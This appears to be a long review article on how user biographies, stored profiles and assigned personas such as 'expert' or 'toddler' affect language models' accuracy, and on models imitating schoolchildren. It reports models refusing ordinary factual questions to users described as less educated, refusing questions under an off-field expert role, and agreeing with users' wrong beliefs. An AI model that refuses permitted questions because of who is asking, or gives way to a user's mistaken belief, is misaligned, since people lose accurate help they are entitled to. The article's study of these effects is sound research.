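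A user's interest in the topic sometimes affected a model's score more than their expertise did. On PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 49.2 per cent for users with little authority, such as a high school student preparing a science fair project on the subject, and 44.6 per cent for specialists. Its score fell to 18.1 per cent when Akpinar and colleagues described users with no connection to the question, such as a would-be shipbroker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also fell, from 53.2 to 44.1 per cent.

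A mismatch between the user and the question may also explain some of Claude's refusals in the MIT study, since a villager who likes fishing is unlikely to ask about amniotic eggs. When Claude refused to tell a less educated user when ovulation occurs, it said the question was unrelated to fishing, cars and folk music. But the matched biographies had identical hobbies, and Claude's score still fell much further for the less educated user, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

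Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, came closer to repeating the original test on newer models. They used TruthfulQA and replaced the biographies with short statements that the user had a high school, college or PhD education, or belonged to one of 15 other groups. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy differed by at most 3.8 per cent across the groups. Accuracy also varied little for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and it differed more between education levels than between, say, religions or genders. Some of this variation would occur by chance. A user with a high school education is also a much milder case than Alexei.

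Two other studies from 2025 give no support to a general penalty for less schooling:

- In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20B did equally well on tests of emotional reasoning whether the profile mentioned a bachelor's degree or dropping out of high school. The comparison used only ten profiles, so it could have missed a small effect.
- *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) covers predictions of harmful drug reactions, with social details such as education added to the prompt. ChatGPT-4o did worse when the prompt mentioned a high level of education. A medical version of Llama 3 8B was also less accurate with postgraduates, and more accurate with less educated people.

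These results suggest that a large penalty for low schooling is a feature of Claude 3 Opus and of particular biographies more than of language models in general. Some newer models still show smaller effects, but not always in the same direction.

### Why a model might do this

Perez and colleagues suggested that human raters are partly to blame. After a model's initial training, developers usually adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. A rater who believes a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. The model could then learn to repeat the misconception to anyone who seems likely to believe it.

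There is little evidence for this explanation. GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users on the 437 TruthfulQA questions written to exploit models' weaknesses, but not on the other 380. The explanation predicts this pattern, but a model that had only learned misconceptions from its training text might show it too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings.

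Ratings could also have led Claude to refuse, by training it to avoid misleading people. In one reply, it told a villager that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you". Kabbara told MIT News that training may lead a model to withhold information to avoid misleading a user, even though it "clearly knows the correct answer".

Another proposed cause is the training text. *AI Deception* points out that a question phrased like a textbook tends to precede a textbook answer, while one full of typos may precede a worse reply. Training text also contains human prejudices, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers judged non-native speakers to be less intelligent and competent.

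There is better evidence that models imitate their users. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 openly available models on 190,911 versions of real writing requests that varied in fluency. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and rhetoric, though not their spelling mistakes, and gave noticeably worse responses to the least fluent requests. In a writing task, though, vocabulary and rhetoric are a large part of what makes a response good. A model can imitate a user's speech and still get the facts right. For example, Llama 3 8B answered the man from Memphis with "Shucks! I reckon I can give it a try!" and then chose the correct state.

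Jimmy and Alexei both say that they lack schooling and write in a way that suggests it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the effects of stating an identity and writing in dialect separately, though for race and nationality rather than education. They asked two small open models to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the request was in African American or Singaporean English instead, they almost never refused, and their completions were slightly closer to the original text than after a request in standard English. This suggests that stating an identity can trigger refusals that writing in dialect does not. But Haq and Saldías wrote only a short instruction in dialect, and similarity to Wikipedia is a loose measure of accuracy.

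Even when a model answers wrongly, it may hold the information needed to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to tell whether an answer was true. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe was right 86 to 87 per cent of the time for every group of users, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied more. In the terms used earlier, the user description changed performance but not competence. However, the probe shows only that the information was present, not that the model could have used it.

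### Stored user profiles

Putting a user's biography before an exam question is less artificial than it used to be, because chatbots such as ChatGPT can store details about a user and add them to later conversations. If someone once mentioned leaving school at fifteen, the chatbot may add that fact to a later question about chemistry without showing them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested user profiles covering age, job, education, health, mood and preferences. They took questions whose answers did not depend on the user from three standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, and rewrote them in a conversational style. Adding a profile reduced accuracy by up to 4.3 per cent, and typically by less, across the tests and models they compared, which included GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.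 They did not report accuracy separately by education.

The profiles changed what the answers covered far more than whether they were right. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary mention of the user's details, adding a profile lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 100 to 26.5 and GPT-5.4's from 100 to 86.3. Wang and colleagues describe models turning factual answers into personal advice. An irrelevant remark about the user's job wastes the reader's time but doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

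A profile could also make a model more willing to accept the user's mistakes. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested this with 999 difficult questions on law and philosophy. The user said he strongly believed a wrong option was the answer. This lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With a description of the user added, the drops were 15 and 16 points.

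The description therefore did almost no further harm to accuracy. For eight of the nine models, it did not significantly change how often they agreed with the wrong answer in philosophy. In law, it lowered Mistral Small 3.2's rate of agreement from 67.8 to 57.2 per cent. A user's stated belief seems to reduce accuracy far more than a description of the user does. But Kelley and Riedl chose education at random along with age, income and personality, so the average could have hidden an effect limited to less educated users.

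Past conversations are riskier than a list of traits because they can contain the user's mistaken beliefs. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied cases in which a model answers correctly without a user's history but wrongly with it. They also simulated teaching by having small models put factual questions they could not answer to larger models, which acted as teachers. Learners whose teacher had access to a user's history were 10.5 per cent less accurate on average. The teachers were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a simulated learner may be more easily misled than a person.

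Sun and colleagues argue that a history distorts the model's internal representation of the facts, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that representation to be stable. They studied different models and different kinds of user information, so both could be right. As evidence, Sun and colleagues report that internal activity shifts more when the history leads to a false answer than when the answer stays true. But this would be expected even if the representation of the facts were stable, because they measured activity while the model was producing its answer, and a changed answer contains different words.

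Simple instructions can reduce these effects. Akpinar and colleagues told models to act as an objective question-answering assistant. On a test of short factual questions, adding an unrelated description of the user changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22 per cent of its original value without the instruction and by 0.3 per cent with it. The instruction helped Claude 3 Sonnet much less in proportion, reducing the change from 89 to 58 per cent.

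Zhang and colleagues instead removed personal details from the question before the model answered it, keeping only those that affected the right answer. This reduced the variation between groups of users by an average of 77 per cent across four tests. An optional last step adapts the tone and level of explanation to the user, but keeps the original answer if adapting it changes its meaning.

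## Exam questions for a model told it is an expert or a child

Researchers have also used exam questions to test assigned personas, such as "you are a physics expert". According to *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton business school report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest such prompts in their guides. The hope is that a model told it is an expert will answer more like one.

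### Where the belief came from

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) found some early support for this idea in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They tested Vicuna-13B, an open model, on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose "if you were" a certain person. Vicuna scored highest as an expert in the tested subject, lower as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and lower still as an expert in an unrelated one.

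This ranking doesn't show that expert personas help. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of chemistry questions right with no persona, 60 per cent as a chemist and 52 per cent as a lawyer. The chemist beats the lawyer by eight points, but only because the lawyer persona lowers the score. Salewski and colleagues had no condition without a persona. Their closest comparison was a group of neutral personas such as "average student", and telling a model to answer as an average student could itself lead to wrong answers.

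*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) compared role-play with a baseline, and role-play scored higher on most of twelve tests. The proposed explanation is that a role leads the model to write out its reasoning. But role-play also beat a standard prompt for step-by-step reasoning on most of the tests, so this explanation is incomplete unless roles elicit better reasoning than a direct request does.

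In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) gave nine open models 2,410 MMLU questions, both without a role and under 162 roles, from software engineer to mother. None of the roles did significantly better than the baseline without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than the others, as in Salewski's study. Prompts such as "You are talking to a lawyer" worked a little better than those such as "You are a lawyer".

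Accuracy did rise when Zheng and colleagues chose the best role for each question after seeing the results, but choosing this way counts lucky guesses as successes. A model guessing at random among four options has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries, and the study had 162 roles to choose from. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking a role at random.

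### Experts, a layperson and a toddler

Basil and colleagues used harder questions and newer models. Their first set was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field score 65 per cent on it, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34 per cent. They added 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They chose those subjects partly because models had more room to improve on them.

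They tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, which makes 12,450 answers per model and prompt.

Eight of the personas were world-class experts in fields such as physics, law and history. The other three were a layperson "with no special training in this subject", a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

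The wording of the layperson, child and toddler prompts matters, because the child and toddler prompts describe characters who hold false beliefs. Even the layperson should do badly, given how non-experts score on GPQA. A low score is therefore roughly what a model should produce if it follows these prompts, although Basil and colleagues make the losses sound like a side effect when they write that low-knowledge personas often harm performance.

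Even the baseline had something of a persona, because a system prompt in every condition told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant". The study therefore measures the effect of adding an expert role to that description. The low-knowledge prompts contradicted the description.

On GPQA, no expert persona reliably improved any model's score. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert persona, and Basil and colleagues found nine significant drops in score. Matching the expert to the subject of the question didn't generally help.

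The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher on MMLU-Pro under five expert personas. The engineering persona raised its score by 8.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 14.8. Specialist knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the score under the engineering persona also includes law and chemistry questions. The test had only three subjects, so at least two of the five experts had no questions in their own field. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

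The low-knowledge personas had uneven effects. On GPQA, all three lowered o4-mini's score, but only the toddler persona significantly lowered GPT-4o's. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models. The other two apparently answered much as they did without it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA when told it was a young child than it did at baseline. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of the model, but it could be chance, since they made dozens of comparisons. If the gain is real, the model was capable of more than its baseline score showed.

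Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, or 42 per cent, when told it was an expert in the wrong field. It usually gave a lack of relevant knowledge as the reason. An economist might sensibly decline a physics question, so these refusals may also be faithful to the role, but they don't help a user who added the role to get better answers.

### A loss of accuracy and a disputed cause

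Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas lower accuracy on exam questions. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent with a persona only a few words long, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3 per cent with a full paragraph about the expert's abilities. Some scores for open-ended answers rose, however, so Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a system that learns to apply a persona's style only to questions where it seems to help.

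Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the order in which a model learns. In pretraining, it learns facts by predicting large amounts of text. In later instruction training, it learns to follow requests and adopt a suitable tone and format. They argue that a persona strengthens what the model learned in instruction training. They also suggest that the persona may put the model into a mode that interferes with recalling facts from pretraining.

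Some of their results are consistent with this. Longer personas tended to improve style more and lower MMLU scores more. Telling a model that it was a safety monitor raised its refusals of one set of harmful requests from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent, and models learn to refuse such requests in the second stage.

The evidence about recall is weaker. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that five small models answered correctly. The "matched" persona is the one Hu and colleagues assigned to each subject area, and the last column is an average over their twelve personas.

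| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

All five models lost accuracy, but the size of Llama's loss looks suspicious. Its score on social science questions fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model that only had trouble recalling facts should do no worse than guessing. For social science and a group of miscellaneous subjects, Hu and colleagues used a description of a helpful assistant rather than an expert. Llama lost only six points on the miscellaneous questions with the same description.

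The scoring method may be responsible. Hu and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A to D was most likely to come next as the model's answer to each MMLU question, rather than having the model write one. A model prompted to speak as a distinguished scholar may be about to start a sentence instead, and the probabilities of the four letters may then be a poor guide to the answer it would write.

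Llama's score also depends on its default system prompt. With no persona, removing that prompt lowered the score from 68.4 to 64.0 per cent. If the personas replaced the default prompt, some of the loss came from removing that prompt rather than from adding a persona.

The open-ended test had 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Expert personas raised Qwen's score by 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning, and lowered it by 0.65 for coding. Llama's scores moved in the same direction as Qwen's in seven of the eight categories, which is some evidence of a common pattern.

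But science questions need factual recall, so the theory would seem to predict a loss there. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to better formatting. That could be right, but if tasks are sorted into "recall" and "format" after the results are in, the explanation can fit almost any result. Even so, it fits Mistral's results badly, because that model got worse in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where a persona should help most.

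The expert persona also seems to have disrupted Mistral's reasoning on one question, rather than its recall of a fact. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 at baseline. When told it was an expert mathematician, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, but there is only one, a pair of ones.

A better test of the theory would compare the same model before and after instruction training, and would include an unrelated paragraph as long as the persona. The results show that these small models scored worse with a persona under this marking method, but without those comparisons they don't show why.

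### Names and favourite colours

In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but scored the models' written answers. The 27 tasks, which included MMLU-Pro, covered mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. With a matching expert persona, Llama did significantly better on five tasks, significantly worse on three and about the same on nineteen. Qwen did significantly better on five, significantly worse on two and about the same on twenty. The questions were different, but these results are hard to reconcile with a general loss of recall.

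Across all nine models in the study, expert personas mostly made no significant difference. Details that should not have mattered often did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour, and measured robustness as

robustness = the lowest value, over all irrelevant personas, of (accuracy with the persona − accuracy without it)

A model that ignores irrelevant details would score zero on this measure. The worst drops were almost 30 percentage points. The effect was significant in 14 to 59 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail.

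This measure is harsh because it uses the worst result from twelve names or six colours. If each harmless name independently had a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly worse, at least one of the twelve would look worse 26 per cent of the time. Chance doesn't explain everything, however, because a separate analysis of average effects also found that names and colours lowered accuracy.

In that analysis, personas with a favourite colour ranked below personas with a middle-school education. Some of the loss under a low-knowledge persona may therefore come from adding any description. The Wharton study had no irrelevant persona to compare with its toddler and layperson, so we can't use it to separate the effect of low knowledge from the effect of adding a description.

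Education level had only a small effect. Each step up added 0.7 points on average, so the five steps from "uneducated" to a graduate education would add about 3.5. Real people at those two levels would differ by far more on tests of algebra and physics.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways to stop irrelevant details from affecting the answers:

- They told the model that its expertise and education should shape the answer but irrelevant details should not.
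- They had the model answer without a persona, then revise the answer with one.
- They combined the two methods.

For the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, these fixes brought robustness closer to zero and preserved the results of the expert personas. They generally made matters worse for the smaller models.

The success of the second method suggests that irrelevant details interfere with these models' reasoning rather than their knowledge. The method has a drawback for anyone who wants realistic characters, though, because once the models had a good answer to refer to, their accuracy depended less on the persona's education.

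### Easier to lower than to raise

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, tried to raise models' scores with one persona and lower them with another. They gave seven models 100 word problems from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and repeated the experiment three times. One prompt described a student who excels at mathematics and makes no mistakes. The other described a student who struggles, and asked for realistic errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

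| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 94.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 78.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |

Some of this asymmetry arises because Claude started at 99 per cent, so it could gain at most one point but lose up to 99. Llama 3.1 8B is a fairer case because it had 25 points to gain. It gained 3 points as the strong student and lost almost 29 as the weak one. Adding an example of a strong student's answer raised the gain to 5.6 points, the largest in the study.

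A model can deliberately get wrong a problem it knows how to solve, but telling it that it is an expert doesn't enable it to solve a problem beyond its ability. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues told Claude to check whether its answers suited a weak student and revise them, its accuracy fell to 27 per cent. The same procedure with a strong student left it at 97.7 per cent. Developers also train models to give their best answer by default, so a request for expertise usually repeats what the model is already trained to do.

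An expert persona can still help when a model can do better than its default answer. The persona could do this by leading the model to write out more reasoning, as *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* describes. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) also reports gains from expert roles across reasoning tests and model sizes. Replacing "expert" with "amateur", or leaving the word out, lowered accuracy. These gains conflict with the Wharton results, but the study doesn't establish whether such roles still help models trained to reason before they answer.

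### When a persona carries information

The largest apparent exception to the asymmetry comes from medicine. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by about 20 points on 1,466 emergency department cases of suspected stroke or a similar brief attack. The same personas lowered accuracy by about 10 points on 201 routine cases.

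With the persona, the models chose "emergency" more often whatever the case, by up to 21 percentage points. They hadn't gained any medical knowledge. The persona seems to have moved their default towards sending everyone to emergency care, which would get every true emergency right but every routine case wrong.

Still, the persona did carry some information, because "You are an emergency department physician" implies that the patient is in an emergency department, where serious illness is more common. A doctor would use that fact too. "You are a physics expert" adds no comparable information to a physics question, since the subject is already obvious.

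A very specific expert persona can also give the model a hint about the question. For some of their prompts, Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model read each question and name a suitable expert, such as one in "properties of the ceiling function". These narrow personas produced significant gains on average. But a 2-billion-parameter model might not have recognised the topic on its own, so the label may have given it a little of the larger model's understanding of the question.

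### Expert personas in newer models

The evidence on models released in 2026 comes mainly from open-ended tasks, where an expert persona can affect what a model selects as well as whether it is correct. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in an older model, GPT-4o mini, using 1,140 questions on subjects such as medicine and law. Another model graded the answers out of 5. A general expert prompt raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05.

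Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on newer models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They collected real conversations in which users gave the model a role, then copied each request without the role. Both versions included the same requirements that a program could check, such as an exact number of sentences. The table shows how adding the role changed four of the models' scores, in percentage points of each scale.

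| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |

We can't tell from the correctness scores whether roles make these models more accurate. A language model graded the answers without looking anything up, and the direction of the effect changed when Ji and colleagues used graders from other companies. The gains in depth are more reliable, because they remained when the graders changed and three human raters largely agreed with the scores.

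In one example, adding a role changed which facts the model included, though it presumably had the same information without the role. A user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, its answer included a warning that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can cause swelling in an injured brain.

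The last column shows the clearest drawback of assigning a role. All eight models in the study met fewer of the stated requirements when they had a role, by 17 to 30 points, and this result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Longer, more detailed answers also gave the models more chances to include statistics and institutions that nothing in the conversation supported.

Newer models also raise doubts about the other half of the asymmetry, because a prompt doesn't always keep what a model has learned out of its answers. OpenAI's o1 sounded noticeably different as the weak student but still got 99 per cent of the problems right. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), two versions of GPT-5.6 played people who had never heard of certain real items. Neither version claimed to recognise the items, but their ratings still reflected favourable facts about them. According to *"Act Like a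 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.4 playing a fifth-grader scored 97 per cent on questions where real pupils averaged 69.

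## Models asked to imitate schoolchildren

Trainee teachers can practise on a simulated pupil instead of a real class, and test designers could use a simulated class to find questions that are too hard before any child sits the test. For both uses, the model should make the mistakes a child would make, not just talk like a ten-year-old while answering every question correctly.

### Maxi and the chocolate

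In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate 1,296 children aged one to six. They gave the simulated children false-belief tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue.

In one task, a parent acts out a story with puppets. Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know his mother moved it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, where they know the chocolate is, but by four and a half most children get it right.

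Milička and colleagues supplied the parent's lines one at a time, and the model wrote the child's replies. The model's success generally rose with the child's simulated age. The replies also became longer and more complex, but mostly between ages one and two, whereas real children's sentences keep developing for years. The researchers conclude that the models can downplay their abilities to fit a role.

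Their results for GPT-4 support this less well. In the chocolate task, GPT-4 gave a high share of right answers even when simulating a one-year-old, although that share excludes irrelevant replies, which were more common at that age. One reply, "Cup-cup! Choco!", sounds like a baby but names the right place.

Milička and colleagues also varied how they introduced the child. Some prompts only stated the child's age. Others first asked the model to explain what psychologists know about children's understanding of other minds, or opened with about a hundred lines of real conversation with a child of that age. GPT-4 imitated children best after giving the explanation, while GPT-3.5 did better with the other two kinds of prompt.

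A model could explain the theory and still fail to apply it. One simulated two-year-old gave the correct answer, "Cupboard!", and the model added a note that a child so young would expect Maxi to look where the chocolate was last left. That was the drawer, so the child described in the note would have answered "drawer" and failed the task.

### A reading test for fifth-graders

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken compared models with real pupils on the same questions. They collected answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, covering 750 questions about 156 texts. The questions were multiple-choice, true-or-false or tick-box. They divided the pupils by class into two halves, whose average scores were 68.7 and 66.1 per cent, and used the first half as the standard for the models.

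The prompt told each model to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, aged 10 or 11, who "may not always answer correctly". Six models scored between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent. At both OpenAI and Google, the more capable models scored higher than the cheaper ones, so they were worse at imitating a child. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian lowered the scores of the two models tested by only 0.3 points.

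Balog and Bakken did not test the models without the role, so they can't say exactly how much it lowered the scores. But because no model can score above 100 per cent, the role lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by at most 1.5 points, and any other model's by at most 4.4.

The models also failed to reproduce the spread of the pupils' scores. Balog and Bakken measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups have the same distribution of scores and grows as the distributions overlap less. The divergence was 0.006 between one half of the pupils and the other, and ranged from 0.634 to 0.773 between the models and the pupils. Random guessing came closer to the pupils' distribution than any model did, with a divergence of 0.518.

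Guessing did not do better because its average was closer. It scored 37.8 per cent, about 31 points below the pupils, while the models were 27 to 30 points above them. The difference lies in the spread. Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so if every answer has the same chance of being right, luck alone gives the guessers' scores a standard deviation of

√(0.378 × 0.622 / 30) ≈ 0.089

or about 9 percentage points. For a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, the figure is

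√(0.97 × 0.03 / 30) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points. Some lucky guessers therefore score as well as the weaker pupils, while nearly all the simulated fifth-graders crowd together above 90 per cent.

Guessing also matched the difficulty of individual questions better than the models did, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.24 to 0.33 for the models. The question format probably explains this. A tick-box answer counts as correct only if every box is right, so guessers and most pupils get these questions wrong.

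Instruction training may be one reason the models do too well when imitating schoolchildren. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models before and after this training. The earlier versions were better at predicting what people would write next in a conversation, and their replies were more varied. The study did not test simulated pupils, so this explanation of the reading test results is still a guess.

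### Hiding the text

Balog and Bakken's remedy limits what the model can see instead of relying on the role. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the text and lists a limited number of facts from it, without answering any questions.
2. The program removes the text from the prompt.
3. The model answers the question using only its list.

In the "single reading" version, the model lists up to four facts before it sees any questions, like a child who reads the text once. In the "search" version, it sees the question first and lists up to two facts, like a child who scans the text for an answer. The researchers based these limits on psychological research suggesting that adults can hold about four items in working memory. They did not adjust the limits to fit the pupils' scores.

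The table shows the difference between each model's average score and the pupils' 68.7 per cent, in percentage points.

| Model | Role only | Single reading, four facts | Search, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 |
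| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 |

The single reading closed more than half of the gap for every model and almost nine-tenths for the best two. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's remaining gap was 3.1 points, close to the 2.6-point gap between the two halves of the pupils. The spread of scores also became much more realistic, but even the lowest divergence, 0.086, was far above the 0.006 between real groups.

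The search version barely helped. That makes sense, because 668 of the 750 questions only require finding a piece of information, and a model that has been given the question can copy down the answer before the text disappears.

The single reading makes a model's scores more like a child's but may not make its thinking more childlike. When the researchers had two models list twelve facts and then kept four at random, the results were about as good, so the number of facts mattered more than which ones were kept. A model without the relevant fact gets the question wrong because it lacks information, whereas a child may have read the right sentence and misunderstood it. Balog and Bakken claim only that limiting the information makes the results more realistic, not that it reproduces how a child reads.

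They also tried asking for a lower score, by telling two models to play a below-average reader who answers about two questions in three correctly and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. This had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose gap stayed at 27.7 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's gap fell from 28.5 to 7.3 points, and its mistakes matched the pupils' difficulties slightly better than after the single reading, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.30. For this model, changing the wording achieved most of what the memory limit did, although the prompt stated the target score.

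### Knowing which questions are hard

A test designer needs simulated pupils who struggle with the same questions as real pupils, and matching real pupils' average score doesn't guarantee that. Balog and Bakken showed this by randomly changing a model's right answers to wrong ones until its average matched the pupils'. The model's ranking of the questions by difficulty then had almost nothing in common with the pupils' ranking. The memory limit produced a correlation of at most 0.46, using the search version, which was about half the 0.90 between the two groups of pupils.

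Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had more success by simulating a whole class. They used 631 multiple-choice maths questions from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Each model answered as pupils at four levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", in roughly realistic proportions. The share of simulated pupils who got a question right correlated with the share of real pupils who did, at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

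These results are compatible with models scoring higher than the children they imitate. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so a simulated class that scored 20 points too high on every question would still correlate perfectly with the real class. Such a simulation can help rank questions by difficulty but not predict how many children will pass.

Acquaye and colleagues report that models weaker at maths were better at simulating classes of schoolchildren, but their figures don't fully support this. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 8B answered 83 and 81 per cent of the questions correctly, yet their correlations in grade 8 were 0.72 and 0.44. Something other than mathematical ability must explain much of that difference.

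Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had less success when they asked more than 20 models to estimate directly the difficulty of questions from English, college-entrance and medical exams. Sometimes they gave the models the role of a weak, average or strong student, but individual roles had inconsistent effects. Averaging the estimates across roles raised the mean correlation with real difficulty from 0.28 to 0.35, but averaging several noisy estimates tends to help even if the roles add nothing. When the models answered the questions themselves, they often did well on those that people found hard, and telling them to act as weak students changed this little.

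### A pupil who subtracts the wrong way

The fifth-grader prompt leaves the model to work out what a ten-year-old doesn't know. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so expert methods keep shaping its idea of a beginner. They want designers to specify what a simulated pupil knows, which misconceptions cause its errors, and whether teaching changes those misconceptions.

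Models don't always follow even a detailed specification. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers and trainee teachers had used for practice. One of them, a third-grader called Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. For 325 − 74, he works out 5 − 4 = 1 and 7 − 2 = 5, brings down the 3, and gets 351 instead of 251. His profile says that he doesn't understand borrowing and won't learn it during the conversation.

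Xu and colleagues use the term competence leakage for replies that show more ability than the profile allows. They distinguish two types:

- In knowledge leakage, the pupil solves a problem in a way he shouldn't know. Asked how many of 325 apples would remain after someone took 30, Raphael correctly said 295. His own method gives 315.
- In metacognition leakage, the pupil recognises his misconception or learns when he shouldn't. When a teacher offered a hint, Raphael explained that he had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time.

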